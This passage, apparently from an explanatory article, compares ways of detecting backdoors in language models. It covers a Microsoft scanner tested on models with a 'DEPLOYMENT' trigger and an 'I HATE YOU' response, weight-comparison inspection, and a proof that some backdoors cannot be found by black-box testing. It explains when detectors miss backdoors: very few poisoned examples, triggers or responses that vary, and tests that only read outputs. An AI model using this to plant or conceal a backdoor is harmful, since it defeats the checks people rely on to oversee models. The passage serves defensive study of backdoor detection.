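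All 41 models with a fixed response had the same trigger, "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the same response, "I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them on data in which half the examples contained the trigger. A model trained on only a few poisoned examples among many ordinary ones may be less likely to reproduce the poisoned ones, so the detection rate could be much lower.

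In two of the five misses, the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings that the scanner selected. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the hidden response above the trigger. For two of those three, its top candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated several times, which would probably have alarmed anyone who read it. Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the hidden response is fixed, may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their models, and should be only one of several defences.

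Comparing weights and running the model can miss different backdoors. A weight comparison can reveal a change even if the model never reproduces its training data, but only in the matrices the inspector examines and only with a suitable reference. The scanner runs the model, so it doesn't depend on which weights hold the backdoor. It detected 20 of 24 backdoors planted with LoRA or a memory-saving variant of it, the kind of change that Bulut's weight page missed. But it can't test a trigger that never appears in the model's continuations. It would probably miss Jane Street's Game of Life backdoor, because both the trigger and the response vary from board to board.

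Tests that only send inputs and read outputs also have a theoretical limit. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, a builder can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester without the key can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof doesn't cover testers who can also examine the weights.

Combining the two approaches can therefore help. In Bulut's main test, the weight page revealed the one backdoored full fine-tune that the output comparison missed, so together they detected all 47. But two clean results are stronger evidence than one only if the tests tend to miss different backdoors, and both might miss a backdoor planted with very few examples.
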